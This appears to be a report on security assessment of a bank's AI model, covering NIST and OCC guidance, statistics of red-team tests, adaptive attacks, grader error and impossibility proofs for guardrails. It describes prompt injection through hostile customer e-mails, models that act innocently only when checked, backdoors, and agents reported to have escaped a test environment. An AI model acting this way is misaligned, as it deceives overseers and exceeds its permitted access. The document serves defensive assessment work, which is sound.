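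Secure Controls Framework's *NIST IR 8477-Based Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* starts this adaptation by linking the profile's numbered actions to entries in a general catalogue of security and privacy controls. A bank that already uses the catalogue can see which actions its controls partly cover. Many of the links are only overlaps, so the bank would still have to check which parts of those actions its controls don't cover.

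This reply largely resolves the complaint about thresholds, because the bank knows better than NIST how many bad drafts it can tolerate. It is less convincing for agents, because an organisation can adjust an action that is too general but may not notice one that is missing. The organisations that most need a checklist are the least likely to notice. An assessor should use the profile for suppliers, incidents and records, and take questions about tools and permissions from the bank's own attack-surface map. NIST's attack taxonomy is a better guide than the profile to which attacks a test should include.

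### Is the profile still in force?

The profile, NIST AI 600-1, was never legally binding in itself. President Biden commissioned it in Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, but the revocation did not withdraw the profile. A company that had agreed in a contract to follow it would still have to do so.

The framework behind the profile also remains in place. NIST's topic page links to a concept note for another profile, on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure, so NIST seems to be still working on the series.

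In 2024, NIST promised that future revisions of its generative AI profile would cover more risks and actions, but no revised edition seems to have appeared. The bank should cite the profile by its number and date, and search for newer material under both "AI" and "SI".

### The Cyber AI Profile

The closest thing to a successor on security is a separate document, NIST IR 8596, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025). It applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. That framework lists security outcomes that many organisations already use, such as knowing which devices they own or being able to restore a backup.

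The preliminary draft came out on 16 December 2025 and has three focus areas. "Secure" covers protecting AI systems, "Defend" covers using AI for defence, and "Thwart" covers resisting attackers who use AI. "Secure" and "Thwart" roughly match the two risks in section 2.9 of the older profile. "Defend" is new and would include the bank's tool for sorting security alerts.

NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026), a set of slides from April, includes a sample entry for outcome PR.AA-01, which is that an organisation manages the identities and credentials of its users, services and hardware. The entry advises giving each AI system its own traceable identity. The bank's assistant should therefore have its own account for the refund tool. If it shared a clerk's account, investigators could not tell from the payment records which of them had entered a fraudulent draft. This measure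 is much easier to check than most actions in the generative AI profile.

The slides also show an unresolved dispute about how to set priorities. The preliminary draft gave each outcome one of three priority levels, and commenters asked for clearer definitions. The options were to keep three levels, add a fourth, drop the priorities, or replace them with a rating of how far AI changes ordinary security practice. The sample entry has priority 1 for securing AI systems under the first option but is rated only "minimal" under the last, presumably because separate accounts are already normal practice for other software. It would be a bad mistake for an assessor to read "minimal" as "unimportant", so NIST should choose a different word if it adopts that option.

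The final version is probably some way off. NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, the project's renamed web page, still gives the status as "Reviewing Comments" and lists no later draft. The April roadmap included a third public workshop, an initial public draft and possibly a second public draft before the final version. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) lists themes that participants raised in January, including the profile's stability over time, AI attack surfaces, consistent terminology and the need for worked use cases. A document that takes two years to finish will be hard to keep stable if it names particular attacks, but advice such as giving AI systems separate accounts should last.

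### Control overlays for AI systems

NIST's other project, Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS), could supply some of the missing test procedures. It starts from NIST's existing catalogue of security controls, Special Publication 800-53. An overlay is a selection of these controls adapted to one kind of system. NIST expects the controls for AI to be largely similar to those for other software, which fits the bank's experience with its refund tool.

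Building an overlay involves choosing a use case, assessing its security risks, tailoring the controls to them and looking for gaps. The attacks come from NIST's attack taxonomy. The main advantage for an assessor is that the control catalogue has a companion, Special Publication 800-53A, with procedures for checking each control. An overlay could therefore specify which documents to examine, whom to interview and what to test, which the generative AI profile never does.

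NIST planned five volumes in April 2026.

| Volume | Subject | Where the bank could use it |
|---|---|---|
| IR 8605 | Overview and method | Planning the assessment |
| IR 8605A | Predictive AI | The model that screens payments for fraud |
| IR 8605B | Generative AI | Answers to customers and summaries for clerks |
| IR 8605C | Secure development of AI | Fine-tuning the form-filling model |
| IR 8605D | AI agents | The assistant's use of the refund tool |

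In April NIST was drafting the overview and the volume on predictive AI, which forecasts or classifies and doesn't write text. The schedule ran from 2026 into early 2027. Starting with the best-understood systems is a sensible way to test a method, but it is unfortunate for the bank that the volume on agents comes last, because official advice is thinnest there. The overlays are also written for organisations that already have a security programme, a stated risk tolerance and some familiarity with the catalogue. A large bank has all three, while a small company with one chatbot might find the overlays hard to use.

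### What US bank examiners look at

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, left generative and agentic AI out of its updated guidance on model risk because they are new and changing quickly. Model risk is the risk of losses from faulty or misused models. On 4 November 2026 the OCC issued a separate framework to help its examiners review banks' use of generative and agentic AI.

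The framework has sixteen components in six groups: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. Its main principle is that controls could become stricter as the consequences of failure or misuse grow, regardless of how advanced the technology is. For example, the OCC says a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts. The bank's assistant falls between the two, because it enters refunds but can't release them.

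*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, shows that agents now get much more attention. A bank may record who or what can start an agent, which systems it can reach, what it may do and when a person has to step in. Examiners may treat the breadth of an agent's permissions and tools as part of the attack surface. These checks would have caught the refund tool that accepted any account number.

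The framework also distinguishes a human in the loop, who approves an action before it happens, from a human on the loop, who watches and can intervene. The bank's clerk is in the loop for refunds. Nobody is in the loop for replies to customers, and nobody is on the loop either unless someone is actively watching the outgoing mail. An examiner who asked about this would quickly find one of the bank's worst attack paths, which runs from a hostile e-mail to another customer's case notes.

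The framework isn't binding. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), it creates no new expectations, and banks don't have to assess themselves against it or set a separate risk appetite for AI. Its wording is cautious throughout, listing many things a bank "may" or "could" do, so it doesn't supply the missing thresholds either.

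A bank supervised by the OCC would still be unwise to ignore it. Tolomia (2026) relays a Reuters report that the OCC and the Federal Reserve now discuss AI in every routine bank examination, although so far mostly to gather facts. Knowing the likely questions would help a bank prepare its records.

The bank can also save some work by organising those records around the Cybersecurity Framework, which is the basis of the Cyber AI Profile. Newsroom America's *OCC Updates Cybersecurity Supervision Work Program Structure, Keeps Procedures Unchanged* (2026) reports that the OCC also keeps the structure of its cybersecurity examinations aligned with that framework. The imaginary bank is in the EU, so it would deal with OCC examiners only if it had a federally licensed branch or subsidiary in the US. Even without one, it could use their questions in its own review.

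One of those questions goes beyond the generative AI profile. Morrison Foerster's summary of the resilience component mentions outside AI agents that deal with a bank through its ordinary channels. Customers' own assistants may soon send some of the e-mails the bank receives, and they can write hundreds of plausible complaints. Most will be legitimate, but an attacker could hijack a customer's assistant to send hostile text from a genuine address. The bank should therefore limit how many refund drafts one customer can trigger in a day, whether a person or a program writes the e-mails.

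## How much does a clean test result prove?

Suppose the bank switches to a new model version and sends 300 hostile e-mails to the copy of its assistant, and none produces a bad draft. The result is encouraging, but such attacks could still succeed often enough that the bank should worry.

### What 300 failed attacks can rule out

For independent attempts with success probability *p*, the chance that all *n* fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

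Upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*

If 300 attack attempts all fail, the upper bound on the attack's success rate is about 1%. If the true rate were higher, 300 failures in a row would happen less than one time in 20.

At a 1% success rate per try, an attacker with 100 independent tries has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) calculates a 98% chance with 400 tries.

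The formula also gives the number of clean attempts a tester needs. After *n* clean attempts, an attacker who makes *n* attempts of the same kind could still have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once under the bound. To get that chance below 5%, the tester needs about 58 clean attempts for each attempt the attacker can make. Against 100 hostile e-mails, that means more than 5,800, which is feasible on a copy but not in a live mailbox.

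Most public test sets are too small to find rare failures. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), a model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000 would have a 73% chance of getting through a well-known set of 313 prompts without a failure. Reducing that chance below 5% takes about 3,000 prompts, but the largest of the eight sets the paper reviewed has 2,100. For a model that fails once in 100 prompts, 299 are enough, and seven of the eight sets have that many.

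The bank's clean result on 300 e-mails is still useful. The old version produced a bad draft about 1.5% of the time, and at that rate it would get through 300 e-mails without one in only about 1 of every 100 tests, so the new version is probably better at resisting these particular e-mails.

### Why real attempts are not independent

The 300 e-mails might consist of 60 wordings, each sent five times. Repeats help because the model's answers are partly random, but they don't show how the model would respond to a 61st wording. If the five copies of a wording always succeeded or failed together, the bank would in effect have 60 trials, and the upper bound would rise from 1% to almost 5%. The right bound is probably between those two figures.

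A similar problem arises when a tester keeps revising one attack. *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, counts the whole sequence as one trial with a fixed budget, so a tester who tries one idea 50 times without success would report one failure.

Real attackers also stop using wordings that fail and repeat the ones that work. Once they find a wording that succeeds half the time, the 1% average no longer applies, so the 63% figure can be much too low. It can also be too high if the model reliably resists everything an attacker knows how to write, because the hundredth attempt is then no more likely to work than the first.

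More fundamentally, the bound applies only to the kind of attack that was in the test. It assumes that future e-mails come from the same pool as the test e-mails, but an attacker has no reason to draw from that pool. If all 300 were plain text in English, the test doesn't show whether an attack in a photographed receipt or a Polish message would also fail.

Medical researchers use the same 3/*n* rule for side effects that didn't appear in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to ask how thoroughly a trial looked for harm, as well as how many patients it followed and for how long. The same questions apply to a security test, but attackers, unlike side effects, try to avoid detection.

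### Fixed test sets and attackers who adapt

A fixed test set is a list of attacks written before the test. It is cheap and repeatable, which makes it good for comparing two versions of an assistant. However, developers may have trained a defence on the same or similar attacks. In an adaptive test, the testers study the defence and change their attacks until one works or their budget runs out.

Attack success rates can be far higher when attackers adapt to a defence than when it is tested on a fixed set of attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. For two defences that work by changing the prompt, the rate rose from as low as 1% on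 a fixed set to above 95%. For a model trained to resist injection, it rose from 2% to 96%. Of four filters tested, the most resistant failed against adaptive attacks 71% of the time.

People also found attacks that the automated search missed. On a selected group of scenarios, the search succeeded in 69%, while human participants succeeded in all of them. But more than 500 people took part, and a scenario counted as broken if any of them succeeded, so a single person would have done worse.

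These rates apply to a determined, well-informed attacker. Nasr and colleagues assumed ample computing power, and their search against the filters had access to each filter's confidence score. A fraud group writing to the bank would see only the assistant's replies. The bank should therefore expect a lower rate in practice, though it can't tell from these results how much lower.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found a smaller gap between fixed and adaptive tests. On one small model, the average success rate of the best attack on each defence rose from 21.7% in the fixed test to 41.8% in the adaptive test. On another, it rose by 11.5 percentage points. The choice of cases may explain part of the rise, because the fixed test used 420 cases and the adaptive test used 40 from a vulnerable subset. Even so, some defences that did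 best on the fixed test failed up to half the time on the adaptive one.

There is no reliable way to convert a fixed-set score into an adaptive one. The bank should keep its fixed e-mails for detecting changes and pay for an adaptive test before it makes an important decision, such as giving the assistant a new tool. The result should include how much effort the testers made, because if two testers find nothing in two days, the bank still knows little about what an attacker could do in two months. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) records the cost of each attempt as well as the success rate, and tests the whole system, including its filters.

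Adaptive testing can also exaggerate a weakness. Suppose a tester tries 200 wordings ten times each, and every wording has a true success rate of 5%. About two wordings will succeed three or more times by luck alone, and the tester may report a 30% success rate. *AI Security Leaderboard* deals with this by screening attacks lightly, then putting the promising ones through a confirmation test with stated error rates. The bank's testers could do the same by sending their best wording another 200 times.

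### Graders that misjudge success

Testers usually use a program or a second language model to decide which attacks succeeded, because nobody can carefully read thousands of replies. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* explains that a keyword rule, a refusal detector and a language model with written criteria can produce different success rates for the same replies. Nasr and colleagues warn that attacks can fool automated graders as well as the model under test, and they checked their own successful attacks by hand.

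A grader's reported rate depends on two kinds of error:

Reported rate = true rate × share of successes it catches + (1 − true rate) × false-alarm rate

If the true success rate is 1% and the grader catches 80% of successes but wrongly flags 2% of failures, the measured rate will be about 2.8%. False alarms also add up over repeated attempts. With a false-alarm rate of 1% and independent errors, there is a 63% chance of at least one false success in 100 failed attempts.

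When a test result is clean, the greater danger is that the grader missed successful attacks. If it misses half of them, 300 attempts without a flag are consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2%, twice the usual bound.

The bank can avoid most of this problem for refunds. The tool's log shows whether a draft exists, and ordinary code can compare it with the ledger. Replies to customers are harder to grade because the assistant might paraphrase another customer's case notes. Staff should therefore read a random sample of the replies that the grader passed. If they read only the flagged ones, they will find the false alarms but none of the misses.

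### Test copies that differ from the live system

Suppose the bank set up the copy of the assistant correctly, so it can open only the notes of the customer who wrote to it, but a configuration mistake lets the live assistant open every customer's notes. The copy would pass every test for leaks between customers. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang argue that a privacy test must specify where the data is, because a safeguard for data in one place may not protect data in another. For example, preventing a model from repeating its training data doesn't stop a search tool from returning documents the user has no right to see.

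OpenAI's July 2026 evaluation, which led to the break-in at Hugging Face, shows that a test environment can pass validation and still have exploitable flaws. According to the company's account, summarised in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* (Kang and Kim, 2026), OpenAI had tested and validated the isolated environment, but its agents combined several unknown flaws and got out through the package registry, the one component with limited internet access. The validation had not covered what the agents went on to do. The models also ran without their production safeguards, so their behaviour was not a fair measure of the product customers use.

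Before relying on a copy, the bank's assessor should export the settings of both systems and compare account permissions, tool limits, filters and the date of the policy library. The assessor should also run a few harmless checks on the live system, such as trying to open one test customer's notes from another's account.

### Models that recognise a test

A test result is also unreliable if the model behaves differently when it can detect the test. One of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke runs the model a second time as a check. Attacks written without knowledge of the check succeeded 76% of the time. When attackers knew about it, they got the model to behave innocently only during the check, and the success rate rose to 95%. A model with a backdoor could also pass a test if the backdoor's trigger occurred only in real use.

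Someone deliberately caused the difference in these cases, so they don't show how often an ordinary model does this unprompted. But tests often contain cues that they are tests. For example, a test mailbox may contain only invented names, tidy grammar and an improbable number of refund requests.

The bank can check whether the model behaves differently when it recognises a test by sending 400 hostile e-mails in two forms, one obviously artificial and the other closely modelled on real mail. If the artificial set produces two bad drafts and the realistic set produces 12, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and the bank should disregard the lower figure. Equal results would be only mildly reassuring, because the model might have recognised both sets as tests.

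### What NIST's proof does and does not show

On 9 June 2026 NIST announced a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt. Apostol Vassilev, lead author of NIST's attack taxonomy, wrote the proof. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) builds on Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem, which shows that any consistent set of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved.

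Vassilev starts with an ideal system that accepts prompts of any length and has unlimited computing power. A policy forbids some prompts. There are infinitely many of these, because anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt with harmless text. A checker accepts a statement only if the statement is true and comes with a proof that the checker can verify. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Choose a number *n* and consider the statement "every program that outputs prompt *x* is longer than *n* bits".
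2. There are only finitely many programs of *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.
3. Write a program that goes through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, and outputs the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof of the statement.
4. This program consists of a fixed amount of code and the number *n*, which takes up only about log₂ *n* bits. If *n* is large, the whole program is shorter than *n* bits.
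5. If the program ever output a prompt, that prompt would have a program shorter than *n* bits, and the proof would be wrong. So the search never succeeds, and the checker can't verify some true statements.

This is essentially Gregory Chaitin's 1974 version of Gödel's theorem, and it limits what a checker can prove. But the unprovable statement is about the length of programs that output a prompt, and a guardrail can block the prompt without determining that length. For example, a policy that forbids every prompt containing the word "refund" covers infinitely many prompts, including extremely complex ones, and a one-line filter blocks them all.

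The theorem therefore doesn't establish Vassilev's conclusion that some hostile prompts will evade any policy. Step 3 is also awkward, because a program can go through all forbidden prompts up to a given length only if it can tell them from permitted ones, and a program that can do that is already a perfect filter.

A second theorem covers real models, which accept a limited amount of text. The number of forbidden prompts is therefore finite, and a complete list of them would in principle be a perfect filter. Vassilev is right that nobody has the resources to test every possible prompt, but that is a practical obstacle that can be shown without Gödel's work. The proof also has a gap. If the statement in step 1 is false for every forbidden prompt, Vassilev counts the theorem as satisfied, although the theorem requires a true statement that the checker can't verify.

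There seems to be no published rebuttal of Vassilev's argument, but later work makes its limits easier to see. In *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, Hasan (2026), who credits Vassilev's paper as an inspiration, proves that a fixed verifier can't prove both that an interaction complies with a policy and that its complexity exceeds some threshold. The verifier might still be able to prove compliance alone, so Hasan's broader claim that some compliant interactions can't be certified doesn't follow either.

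Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, has a more careful result about a gatekeeper that reads an AI assistant's programs and decides which may run. If the programs can perform any computation and run forever, no rulebook based on checkable evidence can approve all the safe ones without also approving an unsafe one. Watching a program will eventually expose any forbidden action, but it can't clear every safe program, however long it continues. Kang and Kim apply similar reasoning to security tests: one working attack proves a system unsafe, but a list of passed tests can't prove it safe, however good the AI that looks for attacks.

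These are worst-case results. Pérez-Acle doesn't claim that deployed agents fail, and simulations with 2.2 million random programs suggest that the hard cases are atypical and come from adversaries. A time limit makes every program checkable, although a checker that is always correct needs almost all of that time for some programs. A gatekeeper can also stay safe by rejecting some harmless requests, as the bank's ledger check does.

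*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) shows that for some models, no prompt filter that runs much faster than the model can tell certain harmful prompts from innocent ones. The proof relies on a cryptographic assumption, and the model in it may behave in a contrived way. The result therefore rules out such a fast filter that protects every possible model, but does not establish how well a filter can protect the model the bank rents.

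NIST draws three recommendations from Vassilev's proof: constant red-teaming, continuous updates to the guardrails, and preparation to limit the damage and recover quickly. They are meant to make a new attack require more resources than attackers have. This is good advice, but the proof gives it little support. The theorem doesn't establish whether an attacker needs ten attempts or a trillion, so the bank can't use it to decide how often to test. An updated set of guardrails is still finite, so the theorem applies to it too.

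The adaptive tests are a much better argument for continuous work, because they show real defences failing against attackers who kept trying. Changes by suppliers are another argument for it. Limiting the damage has the best support of the three, since it helps whether or not anyone can build a perfect filter.

### What an honest assessment report states

A report that says only "no successful attacks" is close to useless. For the new model version, the bank's report might contain these entries, from a fixed test and an adaptive one:

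| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | Model version, system prompt, gateway library and tool settings, each with its identifier |
| Dates | 9 to 20 November 2026 |
| Fixed test | 60 wordings sent five times each, with no bad drafts |
| Adaptive test | Two testers for ten days and about 4,000 attempts. The best wording then produced six bad drafts in 200 new attempts |
| Attacker's assumed knowledge | The system prompt, the list of tools and the assistant's replies, but not the logs |
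| Grading | Refund drafts from the tool's log. Two people read 200 of the replies that the grader passed |
| Differences from the live system | Invented customers and a dummy payment system |
| Left out | Attachments, the summaries in the payment software, backdoors and the supplier's own security |
| Changes that void the result | New model version, system prompt, tool, permission or source of text |

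The summary should lead with the adaptive result. Six of 200 attempts succeeded, a rate of 3%, with a 95% range from about 1% to 6%. A manager who read only about the 300 clean attempts would get the wrong impression.

The entry on assumed knowledge needs to be specific, because "a skilled attacker" can mean almost anything. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang distinguish an attacker who can send prompts and see the answers from one who can send many prompts and use the answers to improve them. They list separately an attacker who controls outside content that the model will read. The bank should test for an attacker with a combination of these abilities, since strangers write the e-mails and also receive the replies.

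A new model version voids both success rates but doesn't affect the ledger check, which is ordinary code. The report should therefore list the ledger check as a separate finding, valid until someone changes the refund tool or the ledger.

A new kind of attack or an unannounced change by the supplier can also make a result out of date. The report should therefore have an expiry date, perhaps three months after the test, and name the person who must decide whether the assistant may keep drafting refunds after that.
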